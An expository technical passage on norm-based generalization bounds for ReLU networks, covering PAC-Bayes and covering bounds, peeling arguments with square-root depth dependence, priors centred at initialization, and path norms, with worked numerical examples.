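PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply to predictors that draw their weights at random from a distribution $Q$. This distribution is called the posterior, but it may depend on the training data in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. The bounds compare $Q$ with a prior $\pi$, a distribution fixed before seeing the data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio of $Q$'s density to $\pi$'s. It is zero when $Q=\pi$ and large when $Q$ gives high probability to weights that are improbable under $\pi$.

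Let $w$ be the vector of all learned weights and $u$ random noise, so that $Q$ is the distribution of $w+u$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every choice of $w$ and of the noise distribution satisfies

$$\mathbb E_u L(f_{w+u})\le\mathbb E_u\hat L(f_{w+u})+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2m/\delta)\big)}{m-1}}.$$

The divergence replaces the $\ln|\mathcal F|$ term of the bound for finite classes. If the prior gives equal probability to $N$ predictors and $Q$ always picks the same one, the divergence is exactly $\ln N$. With continuous weights and a smooth prior, the divergence would be infinite if $Q$ had no noise, so the method needs the noise.

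Neyshabur splits the right-hand side into the training error of $f_w$, the average increase in training error due to the noise (the "expected sharpness"), and the KL term. More noise raises the expected sharpness and lowers the KL term. Sharpness alone can't measure complexity, because rescaling the ReLU layers changes the network's response to noise of a given size but not the function it computes.

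Another inequality is tighter when the training error is small. If the noisy network makes no training errors, this inequality bounds its test error by $K = 2(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2m/\delta))/(m-1)$ instead of $2\sqrt K$. For $K=0.01$, the bound is 0.01 instead of 0.2.

### From the noisy network to the trained one

People normally use the trained network without noise. To bound the error of this noiseless network, suppose that with probability at least 1/2 the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every input of norm at most $B$. Let $\tilde Q$ be the noise distribution conditioned on this event.

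Under $\tilde Q$, the difference between any two scores changes by less than $\gamma/2$. So if the trained network misclassifies an input, every remaining noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on that input. If a noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the trained network has a margin below $\gamma$ on that example. The trained network's test error is therefore at most the noisy networks' average margin error at level $\gamma/2$ on new data. The PAC-Bayes inequality bounds this error in terms of their average margin error on the training set, which is at most the trained network's $\hat L_\gamma$.

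The truncation increases the divergence by a limited amount. Let $Z\ge1/2$ be the probability of the noise vectors that remain. The divergence of the original $Q$ equals $Z$ times that of $\tilde Q$, plus $1-Z$ times that of the discarded part, minus an entropy term of at most 1. The discarded part's divergence can't be negative, so $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|\pi)\le2(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+1)$. Putting this into the inequality gives

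$$L(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

Nothing here is specific to neural networks. John Langford, John Shawe-Taylor and McAllester had used the same argument for linear classifiers in 2003.

### The proof for ReLU networks

The rest of the proof finds noise that is large enough to keep the divergence small but moves the scores by less than $\gamma/4$. It first rescales the layers to the same spectral norm, $s=(\prod_j\|W_j\|)^{1/d}$. This does not change the function, because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, and it preserves the product of the spectral norms and each ratio $\|W_j\|_F/\|W_j\|$.

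Let the noise entries be independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ (which, without an argument, does not refer to the ReLU). Let the prior be the same distribution, centred at zero. For the noise matrix $U_j$ of one layer, a standard inequality for random matrices gives

$$\Pr\big[\|U_j\|>t\big]\le2h\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)}.$$

Summing the tail bound over the $d$ layers and setting the total to 1/2 shows that, with probability at least 1/2, every $\|U_j\|$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. The logarithm comes from the tail bound, since the spectral norm of a large $h\times h$ Gaussian matrix is only about $2\sigma\sqrt h$.

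By the weight-perturbation bound, the output then moves by at most $e\,d\,B\,s^{d-1}\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. The largest $\sigma$ that keeps this within $\gamma/4$ is

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{4e\,d\,B\,s^{d-1}\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}}.$$

The divergence between two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ is easy to compute. The logarithm of their density ratio at $w+u$ is $(\|w+u\|^2-\|u\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$, and its average is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, because the cross term averages to zero. The number of weights does not appear in this expression. Since $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms,

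$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{16e^2B^2}{\gamma^2}\,d^2\,h\ln(4dh)\left(\prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j\|^2\right)\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|^2}.$$

Each factor has its own origin in the proof.

| Factor | Origin |
|---|---|
| $d^2$ | The effects of noise in $d$ layers add up, so $\sigma$ must shrink like $1/d$ |
| $h$ | The noise matrices have spectral norms of order $\sigma\sqrt h$ |
| $\prod_j\lVert W_j\rVert^2$ | The other layers amplify each layer's noise |
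| $\sum_j\lVert W_j\rVert_F^2/\lVert W_j\rVert^2$ | The squared distance between the centres of posterior and prior |

The prior has to be independent of the data, but its $\sigma$ depends on $s$, which comes from the trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore fix a grid of possible values of $s$ in advance, prove the bound for each, and use the grid value within $s/d$ of the true $s$. As in the covering proof, this spacing introduces at most a factor of $e$, which affects only the constant in the bound.

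The grid can be short because the bound holds trivially for most values of $s$. If $s^d<\gamma/(2B)$, the scores are so small that every training margin is below $\gamma$ and $\hat L_\gamma=1$. If $s^d>\gamma\sqrt m/(2B)$, the bound exceeds 1. About $dm^{1/(2d)}$ grid values cover the range in between, or about 17 for ten layers and 50,000 examples. Bartlett and colleagues need a grid for two norms in every layer, but here the rescaling leaves a single spectral norm to approximate, and the Frobenius norms need no grid because the divergence uses their actual values.

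For a margin threshold $\gamma$ chosen in advance, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ReLU network of depth $d$ and width $h$ satisfies

$$L(f)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\prod_j\|W_j\|^2\sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2/\|W_j\|^2}{\gamma^2m}+\frac{\ln(dm/\delta)}m}\right).$$

In the numerical example, the bound is roughly $\sqrt{10^2\times100\times40/50{,}000}\approx2.8$. With the paper's constants, the permitted noise is $\sigma\approx8\times10^{-5}$, or 0.4% of a typical weight of size 0.02. The divergence is about 2.9 billion, far more than the 50,000 examples, and the full inequality gives a bound of about 970 if the grid contains $s=1$.

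### Comparison with the covering bound

Both bounds contain $B\prod_j\|W_j\|/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, so the comparison comes down to the remaining factor. With reference matrices equal to zero, it is

$$\left(\sum_j\Big(\frac{\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}\quad\text{against}\quad d\sqrt h\left(\sum_j\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The bound in the preprint by Bartlett and colleagues used the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm instead of the (2,1) norm, so for layers with equal norms, comparing it with the PAC-Bayes bound means comparing the $\ell_1$ norm with $\sqrt h\,\|W_j\|_F$. The $\ell_1$ norm ranges from $\|W_j\|_F$, when the matrix has a single non-zero entry, to $h\|W_j\|_F$, when all entries have equal magnitude. The preprint's bound was therefore smaller for very sparse weights, and the PAC-Bayes bound was smaller for dense ones. The two were similar when each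 unit had about one large weight.

The table gives the rough sizes for ten layers of width 100, with every spectral norm equal to 1 and $B=\gamma=1$.

| Every weight matrix has | Preprint, $\ell_1$ | Published, (2,1) | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero entry | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| One non-zero row of 100 equal entries | 1.4 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Entries of $\pm0.02$ everywhere (as in the example) | 28 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
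| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Against the published version, the PAC-Bayes bound is never smaller, apart from constants and logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues derive this from two inequalities. First, the sum of $h$ row lengths is at most $\sqrt h$ times the root of the sum of their squares:

$$\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}\le\sqrt h\,\|W_j\|_F.$$

Second, Jensen's inequality gives, for any $d$ non-negative numbers,

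$$\Big(\sum_ja_j^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\le d\,\Big(\sum_ja_j^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Applying the first inequality to each layer and the second to the resulting ratios shows that the covering factor is at most the PAC-Bayes factor. Neyshabur and colleagues added a note to their paper calling the (2,1) bound strictly better, but the two bounds are equal when the rows within each matrix all have the same norm and all layers have the same ratio. The numerical example meets both conditions, so both bounds equal 2.8.

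Constants can change which bound is smaller. In the example, the covering bound with Yang's constants is about 4,600, compared with 970 for the PAC-Bayes bound. Both values exceed 1, so neither bound constrains the error rate.

Neyshabur and colleagues also showed that, if the product of spectral norms is about as small as the margin allows, and again ignoring logarithms, their bound improves on the VC bound when $\|W_j\|_F$ is well below $\sqrt{h/d}\,\|W_j\|$. In the example, the ratio $\|W_j\|_F/\|W_j\|$ is 2 and the limit $\sqrt{h/d}$ is 3.2. A large Gaussian matrix has a ratio of about $\sqrt h/2$, which is below the limit only for networks of fewer than four layers. They conclude that norm-based bounds can improve on the VC bound only if the weights have some structure, such as low rank or many small rows.

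The PAC-Bayes proof has the advantage of being easy to modify. For instance, the second inequality is loose when layers differ, because the proof adds the same noise to every rescaled layer. Choosing a separate noise level $\sigma_j$ for each layer means minimizing $\sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2/\sigma_j^2$ for a fixed $\sum_j\sigma_j$. This is the same problem as dividing the error among the covers, and it gives the same exponent of 2/3, but it requires a grid for every layer.

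Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, extend this approach by optimizing the entire covariance matrix of a layer's noise, with more noise in directions that hardly affect the output. They control the length of the resulting change in the output instead of the spectral norm of the noise. Different assumptions about the layer's sensitivity, such as a diagonal, low-rank or circulant structure, lead to different bounds, some of which are earlier PAC-Bayes results and others of which are tighter.

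### Measuring weights from their initialization

The prior can be centred at any point that does not depend on the data, such as the random initial weights $W_j^0$, which are drawn before training. This choice replaces $\|W_j\|_F^2$ in the sum with $\|W_j-W_j^0\|_F^2$, so the initial weights play the same role as the reference matrices $M_j$ in the covering bound. The product still contains the full spectral norms. Rescaling the layers would now move them away from the centre of the prior, but one can instead leave the layers unscaled and make each layer's noise proportional to its spectral norm, again with a grid for every layer.

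Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, explain why the centre of the prior matters. Under a standard initialization, the spectral norm of a hidden layer stays roughly constant as the width $h$ grows, while its Frobenius norm grows like $\sqrt h$. An untrained network is independent of the data, so by Hoeffding's inequality its generalization gap is of order $1/\sqrt m$ at any width. But the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows like $h^{d-2}$ for depth $d$, so doubling the width of a ten-layer network multiplies the product by 256. Measuring the weights' distance from zero therefore fails to track the generalization gap even before training.

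They also measured how far training moves the weights, using networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The total distance mostly stayed constant or fell as the width increased, with at most a slight rise at very large widths. It was larger when some labels were random, and it grew with the number of examples $m$, typically between $m^{0.25}$ and $m^{0.4}$. If nothing else in the bound changed, a hundred times as much data would then reduce the bound by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2, instead of the factor of 10 if the distance stayed constant.

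Centring the prior at initialization instead of zero removes one factor of $\sqrt h$ from the PAC-Bayes bound but leaves another. Suppose each of ten Gaussian-initialized layers has spectral norm 1 before and after training and moves a Frobenius distance of 1. With $B=\gamma=1$ and 50,000 examples, the rough size of the bound at width 100 is about 7 with the prior centred at zero and 1.4 with it centred at initialization. At width 10,000, the corresponding values are about 700 and 14.

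Nagarajan and Kolter credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with first centring a PAC-Bayes bound for neural networks at the initialization. Dziugaite and Roy trained the noisy network to minimize the bound itself, and in 2017 they obtained values below 1 on a two-class version of MNIST. Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether distance from initialization alone could give a bound without any width. They proved one for networks of purely linear units, though it grows exponentially with depth, and left ReLU networks open. (Another PAC-Bayes bound of theirs uses quantities measured on the training data.)

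### Can the width disappear?

For a linear predictor with one output, the centre makes no difference. Shifting every weight vector by a fixed $w_0$ adds the same function to every predictor, and that function's correlation with random signs is zero on average. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, showed that the centre can matter when the weights form a matrix. They consider functions $x\mapsto\phi(Wx)$, where $W$ lies within some Frobenius distance of $W_0$ and $\phi$ is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant 1 that may combine the units in any way.

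If $W_0=0$, there is a bound that does not depend on width or input dimension, but the number of examples it requires is exponential in the squared distance limit divided by the squared accuracy. There is no such bound when $W_0$ is nonzero, because for every $m$ and every $\varepsilon\le1/4$, there are a $W_0$ with spectral norm $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ and a function $\phi$ for which the matrices within distance 1 of $W_0$ can produce all $2^m$ labellings of some $m$ points with margin $\varepsilon$.

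In the construction, $W_0x_i$ encodes the example's index $i$. A small matrix added to $W_0$, with non-zero entries in only half a column, encodes the whole list of labels in the other units. The function $\phi$ then looks up entry $i$ of the list.

The network needs $2m$ units, so a bound with a factor of $\sqrt{h/m}$ does not shrink as $m$ grows, and the example is consistent with it. The example is also consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which allows such a $\phi$ but measures distance in the (2,1) norm. If half a column consists of $m$ equally large entries and has Frobenius norm 1, its (2,1) norm is $\sqrt m$.

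Learning can succeed even when uniform convergence fails. Magen and Shamir give a similar construction in which $\phi$ is convex, so stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights one example at a time, can find a nearly optimal $W$ from a number of examples that does not depend on the network's size.

Ordinary activations act on each unit separately, so a single layer cannot perform this kind of lookup. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, Magen and Shamir proved a bound around a non-zero $W_0$ that is polynomial in the norms and contains neither the width nor the input dimension. They do not know whether such a bound requires smoothness, which the ReLU lacks. Their bound for deeper networks requires $W_0=0$. It does not contain the width, but it does contain the factor $(\ln m)^{3(d-1)/2}$, which is about $10^{14}$ for ten layers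 and 50,000 examples.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, removed the smoothness assumption for one hidden layer, leaving only a logarithmic dependence on the width. For a network with one output, let $w_k$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit $k$, $w_k^0$ their initial values and $v_k$ the unit's outgoing weight. Their main term is proportional to the path norm of the change,

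$$\sum_{k=1}^h|v_k|\,\|w_k-w_k^0\|.$$

This is at most $\|v\|\,\|W-W^0\|_F$, and it can be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt h$ if training changes only one unit. A second term depends on $\|v\|$ and on the hidden units' outputs at initialization. For ReLU networks with limits on $\|v\|$ and $\|W-W^0\|_F$, they proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

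They evaluated the bound, with all constants, for networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST or airplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. It stayed below 1 at every width, up to 262,144 hidden units and about 270 million weights trained on 13,007 images of digits. Each earlier bound they computed, including the covering and PAC-Bayes bounds, was at least 1 in some setting. However, the tasks were easy, and training on the digits stopped after 20 epochs or as soon as the training error fell below 0.1, which limits how far the weights can move.

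## Removing layers one at a time: from exponential to square-root dependence on depth

The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds both grow at least like $d^{3/2}$ with depth $d$, even when every spectral norm is 1. An older method, called peeling, bounds the Rademacher complexity directly, without covers or noise. It removes one layer at a time until only a linear predictor is left, and each removal increases the bound by a known amount. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) used peeling to obtain a bound that grows exponentially with depth. Golowich and colleagues later changed one step of the argument and reduced the exponential factor to $\sqrt d$.

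### Peeling off one layer

Take ReLU networks with a single real output, and let $M_j$ be an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $j$. The last layer is then a vector $w_d$ of length at most $M_d$. Write $g(x)$ for the signals that enter the layer before it. As with a linear predictor, the best $w_d$ points along the random sum that it multiplies, so

$$\sup_{w_d}\sum_i\xi_i\,w_d^\top\sigma(W_{d-1}g(x_i))=M_d\,\Big\|\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma(W_{d-1}g(x_i))\Big\|.$$

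Next comes the matrix $W_{d-1}$. Let $w_k$ be its $k$-th row, which holds the incoming weights of unit $k$, and let $u_k$ be the same row rescaled to length 1. The ReLU is positively homogeneous, so the length of each row can move outside the activation:

$$\Big\|\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma(W_{d-1}g(x_i))\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|w_k\|^2\Big(\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma(u_k^\top g(x_i))\Big)^2.$$

The squared lengths $\|w_k\|^2$ add up to at most $M_{d-1}^2$, and each one multiplies a number that depends only on the direction of its row. The sum of these products is largest when the row with the largest such number has squared length $M_{d-1}^2$ and all other rows are zero. The supremum over permitted matrices therefore equals the supremum over a single neuron whose incoming weights have length $M_{d-1}$, however wide the layer is.

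What remains is the absolute value of one random sum, $|\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma(u^\top g(x_i))|$. The contraction inequality removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2. Pulling out $u$ then leaves $\|\sum_i\xi_i\,g(x_i)\|$, which has the same form as the expression after the first step but involves one layer fewer. After $d-1$ rounds only the inputs are left, and their random sum has an expected length of at most $B\sqrt m$. The result is

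$$\mathcal R\le\frac{2^{d-1}B\prod_{j=1}^dM_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

In the numerical example, peeling contributes a factor of $2^9=512$ and the Frobenius norms contribute $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Dividing by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ gives about 2,300.

### Which norms remove the width

Neyshabur and colleagues proved this for a whole family of norms. The $\ell_p$ norm of a list of numbers is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of their absolute values, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value. The group norm $\|W^\top\|_{p,q}$ takes the $\ell_p$ norm of each unit's incoming weights and then the $\ell_q$ norm of the results. With $p=q=2$ it is the Frobenius norm, and with $p=2$ and $q=1$ it is the (2,1) norm from the covering bound. For finite $p$, the general result is

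$$\mathcal R\le\Big(2\,h^{\max\{0,\,1-1/p-1/q\}}\Big)^{d-1}\prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j^\top\|_{p,q}\;\mathcal R_{\text{lin}},$$

where $\mathcal R_{\text{lin}}$ is the complexity of linear predictors whose weights have $\ell_p$ norm at most 1.

The bound does not depend on the width $h$ when $1/p+1/q\ge1$, because giving the whole budget to one unit still yields the largest value. When $1/p+1/q<1$, spreading the budget evenly over all $h$ units yields a larger value, by a factor that is a power of $h$ at every hidden layer.

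| Quantity limited in each layer | $p$ | $q$ | $1/p+1/q$ | Width factor per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |
| Sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | none |
| Sum of all squared weights | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row | 1 | $\infty$ | 1 | none |
| Largest Euclidean length of any row | 2 | $\infty$ | 0.5 | $\sqrt h$ |
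| Sum of all fourth powers | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | $\sqrt h$ |

With nine hidden layers of width $h = 100$, a factor of $\sqrt h$ per layer multiplies the bound by a billion. A lower bound in the same paper shows that some dependence on width is unavoidable in such cases for networks with at least three layers.

The Frobenius case also applies to weight decay, which penalizes the sum $S$ of all squared weights during training. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of the Frobenius norms is at most $(S/d)^{d/2}$, with equality when all layers have the same norm. In the example, $S=40$, so the product can be at most $4^5=1{,}024$, which is its actual value.

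### The origin of the factor of 2

The absolute value $|z|$ is the larger of $z$ and $-z$, so its expected supremum is at most the sum of the expected suprema of $z$ and $-z$. These two are equal because the random signs are symmetric, which gives the factor of 2. Without the absolute value, removing the ReLU would not add this factor.

Some activations avoid this depth factor. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, so a class of such networks contains the negative of each of its functions, and the absolute value does not change the supremum. For activations with this symmetry and Lipschitz constant 1, and with limits on the $\ell_1$ norm of each row of the weight matrices, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound that depends on depth only through the product of the norms. The ReLU lacks this symmetry because its output is never negative.

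They also gave a small example showing that peeling of this kind cannot avoid an exponential factor for the ReLU. Suppose two of the functions available at some layer take the values $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ on three inputs, and all the others are weighted averages of these two. The next layer can subtract half of the second from half of the first and apply the ReLU, which gives $(\tfrac12,0,0)$. Adding this function raises the Rademacher complexity by a twelfth, even though the new unit's incoming weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of only 1. A proof that allows for the worst case at each layer separately must therefore include a factor above 1 for each layer, and these factors multiply.

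### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues kept the factor of 2 but changed what it multiplies. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$m\,\mathcal R=\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_i\xi_if(x_i)\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i\xi_if(x_i)\Big).$$

They then peeled the layers inside the exponential. This requires a lemma that holds for every convex, increasing, non-negative function $G$ and every class of vector-valued functions $g$:

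$$\mathbb E\sup_{g,\;\|W\|_F\le M}G\Big(\Big\|\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma(Wg(x_i))\Big\|\Big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E\sup_gG\Big(M\,\Big\|\sum_i\xi_i\,g(x_i)\Big\|\Big).$$

The proof of the lemma repeats the earlier peeling step. Homogeneity lets us move the row lengths outside the activation, we can assign the whole norm to a single neuron, and splitting the absolute value into two cases gives a factor of 2. But this factor is now outside $G$, while the norm limit $M$ stays inside. With $G(z)=e^{\lambda z}$, each layer therefore doubles the expected exponential rather than the random sum.

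Let $M=\prod_jM_j$ and $Z=M\|\sum_i\xi_ix_i\|$. After all the layers are gone, and with $2^{d-1}$ rounded up to $2^d$,

$$m\,\mathcal R\le\frac1\lambda\ln\big(2^d\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}\big)=\frac{d\ln2}\lambda+\mathbb EZ+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(Z-\mathbb EZ)}.$$

The logarithm turns $2^d$ into $d\ln2$. The mean $\mathbb EZ$ is at most $MB\sqrt m$, as for a linear predictor. The last term measures how much $Z$ fluctuates. Flipping one sign $\xi_i$ changes $Z$ by at most $2M\|x_i\|$, so a standard inequality for functions of independent variables bounds the last term by $\lambda M^2B^2m/2$.

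A small $\lambda$ makes the first term large, and a large $\lambda$ makes the last term large. The best choice is $\lambda=\sqrt{2d\ln2}/(MB\sqrt m)$, which makes the two equal. For ten layers, each is then 1.86 times $MB\sqrt m$. With $\lambda=1/(MB\sqrt m)$ instead, the first term would be 6.9 times $MB\sqrt m$ and would grow linearly with depth. The theorem is

$$\mathcal R\le\frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot d}+1\big)\prod_{j=1}^dM_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

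The same expression appears in a simpler problem. The largest of $N$ random quantities with Gaussian-like tails typically exceeds their common mean by at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations, which is $\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot d}$ when $N=2^d$. Each factor of 2 thus doubles the number of cases, and even exponentially many cases raise the maximum only slightly.

Golowich and colleagues point out that bounding the expected value of $G$ at the end of the proof is difficult for functions that grow faster than the exponential, which might otherwise give an even weaker dependence on depth. They removed the depth factor altogether by a different method, under further conditions on the norms.

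### What the square-root bound gives

In the numerical example, the bound is about 14.5 without constants and 21.6 with them, compared with 2,300 from the 2015 bound. It is still far above 1 because the product of Frobenius norms is 1,024, whereas the product of spectral norms is 1. The theorem is for a single output, but the argument extends to several outputs followed by a Lipschitz loss. The table varies the Frobenius norm of each layer and fixes $d=10$, $h=100$ and $B=\gamma=1$, with spectral norms of 1 and rows of equal length. All entries are rough estimates.

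| Frobenius norm of each layer | Peeling, 2015 | Peeling with $\sqrt d$ | Covering bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 0.82 | 2.1 |
| 2 (the example) | 2,300 | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | $2.3\times10^{10}$ | $1.4\times10^8$ | 14 |

Ignoring constants, the $\sqrt d$ bound is smaller than the covering bound only when each Frobenius norm is below about 1.67. The squared singular values of each matrix then sum to less than 2.8, out of a possible 100. However, the $\sqrt d$ bound has much smaller constants. For two classes, the margin bound doubles the complexity, from 21.6 to about 43, while the full covering and PAC-Bayes inequalities give about 4,600 and 970.

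The bound does not depend explicitly on the width $h$, but the norms in it can grow with width. In a ten-layer network with a standard initialization, each of the eight matrices between hidden layers has a Frobenius norm that grows like $\sqrt h$, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by at least 16 before training starts. The norms can also grow much more slowly. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained networks with two hidden layers to solve a differential equation. As the width rose from 16 to 512, the number of weights grew 785-fold, but the median product of the layers' norms grew only 3.8-fold. These networks were shallow and the solution was very smooth, so the result may not carry over to deep image classifiers.

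*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to estimate sampling error when learning functions built from simple parts that each depend on only a few variables. The paper limits the product of Frobenius norms to some $K$ that grows with $m$. A larger $K$ allows a closer approximation of the target function but raises the sampling error, which is of order $K/\sqrt m$. With the best choice of $K$, the convergence rate depends on the number of variables in each part and the number of levels, rather than directly on the total number of variables. The network can be arbitrarily wide.

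Huang and colleagues treat the depth factor as a constant. That factor would matter if the parts formed a binary tree over the inputs, because the depth would then grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 1,024 inputs and Lipschitz parts, their construction has $d = 41$ layers, so the factor $2^{d-1}$ would be about $10^{12}$, compared with 6.4 for $\sqrt d$.

Their rates are slow, however. For a single Lipschitz function of two variables, the mean squared error shrinks like $m^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many examples. The best possible rate for this problem is $m^{-1/2}$, which requires four times as many. Other analyses of norm-constrained networks give faster rates. Jiao and colleagues give $m^{-1/5}$ for the same problem and report that Yunfei Yang and Ding-Xuan Zhou reached $m^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, with one-hidden-layer networks.

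### Limiting each unit's weights

Golowich and colleagues also applied their method to limits on individual units. Suppose the incoming weights of every unit in layer $j$ have an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $M_j$, and let $B_\infty$ be the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. Then

$$\mathcal R\le\frac{2B_\infty\sqrt{d+1+\ln n}\,\prod_{j=1}^dM_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

This version does not require a homogeneous activation. With $\ell_1$ limits, the proof uses the largest of a layer's random sums instead of their Euclidean length. The largest sum comes from a single unit, so the proof does not need to move row lengths outside the activation. The term $\ln n$ comes from the last step, where the proof bounds the largest of $n$ random sums, one for each input coordinate.

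If every weight in the example is $\pm0.02$, each row has an $\ell_1$ norm of 2 and the product is again 1,024. With $\sqrt{d+\ln n}\approx3.8$ and $B_\infty=1$, the bound's rough size is 17.5. If each input has length 1 and is spread evenly over its 100 coordinates, $B_\infty$ is 0.1 and the rough size falls to 1.75.

For other weights the two norms can differ greatly. In a $100\times100$ identity matrix, each row has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, but the Frobenius norm is 10. For ten such layers and $B_\infty=1$, the rough size is 0.017 with the $\ell_1$ limits and $1.4\times10^8$ with the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the smaller of the two for a matrix whose only non-zero row has 100 equal entries. If its Frobenius norm is 1, that row's $\ell_1$ norm is 10.

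### Path norms

A product of layer norms can also be large when the layers hardly interact. In the earlier example, two layers each have a weight of 1,000 but use different hidden units, so the output is always 0 even though the product is a million.

The path norm depends on how the layers connect. A path starts at an input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. The $L^1$ path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path and adds up the results:

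$$\sum_{k_0,\dots,k_{d-1}}\big|(W_d)_{1k_{d-1}}\big|\cdots\big|(W_2)_{k_2k_1}\big|\,\big|(W_1)_{k_1k_0}\big|.$$

In the example with weights of 1,000, every path includes a zero weight, so the path norm is 0. The path norm can be computed without listing the paths. For a plain ReLU network without offsets, it equals the network's output when every weight is replaced by its absolute value and every input coordinate is 1.

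Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the path norm unchanged, because every path through the unit contains exactly one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the two factors cancel. The same rescaling can change the product of the largest row $\ell_1$ norms.

Neyshabur and colleagues proved that the path norm never exceeds this product and that some rescaling of the network makes the two equal. Since this rescaling doesn't change the function the network computes, one can rescale first and then apply the theorem on $\ell_1$ limits to get a bound with the path norm in place of the product. Andrew Barron and Jason Klusowski proved a bound of this form in 2019.

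The path norm also leads to a way to measure the complexity of a function rather than of a network's weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) defines a norm on functions. For the ReLU, this norm is essentially the smallest path norm among all networks of a given depth, and any width, that compute the function. The paper adapts the exponential argument to bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of functions with norm at most 1, and the bound has the same factor of about $\sqrt{d\ln2+\ln n}$.

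The result extends to activations such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, for which rescaling the input changes the shape of the activation. The proof then has to approximate infinitely many shapes with a finite set at each layer, which adds logarithmic terms under the square root. The slope of GELU, which reaches about 1.13, loosens the bound more. Compounded over the hidden layers, it multiplies the bound by about 3 at ten layers and about 160,000 at a hundred.

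Nakhleh and Nowak proved that the factor $\sqrt d$ is unnecessary for ReLU functions of a single variable. Two-layer networks with path norm below a fixed constant can compute every function that networks of any depth compute with path norm at most 1. Deep networks that produce rapid zigzags with few units, such as those in Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound, therefore need large path norms.

### Path norms of trained image classifiers

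Until recently, path-norm bounds did not cover the networks people use in practice. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended them to ReLU networks with offsets, skip connections, pooling and several outputs, though not to the attention layers of language models. The networks it covers need not have layers that can be removed in order, and a limit on the path norm does not limit any single weight. The proof therefore rescales the network so that each neuron's incoming weights have a fixed norm, then peels off neurons in groups by type. The resulting bound still depends on depth only through a square root.

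They evaluated the bound for ResNets trained on 1.27 million ImageNet images. Excluding the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the factor multiplying the path norm was only 0.088 for an 18-layer ResNet and 0.23 for a 152-layer one. The bound for the 18-layer network would have been informative with a path norm of up to about 10, but the actual path norm was $1.3\times10^{30}$. For the deeper networks, the path norm exceeded the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. No choice of margin threshold made the bound informative.

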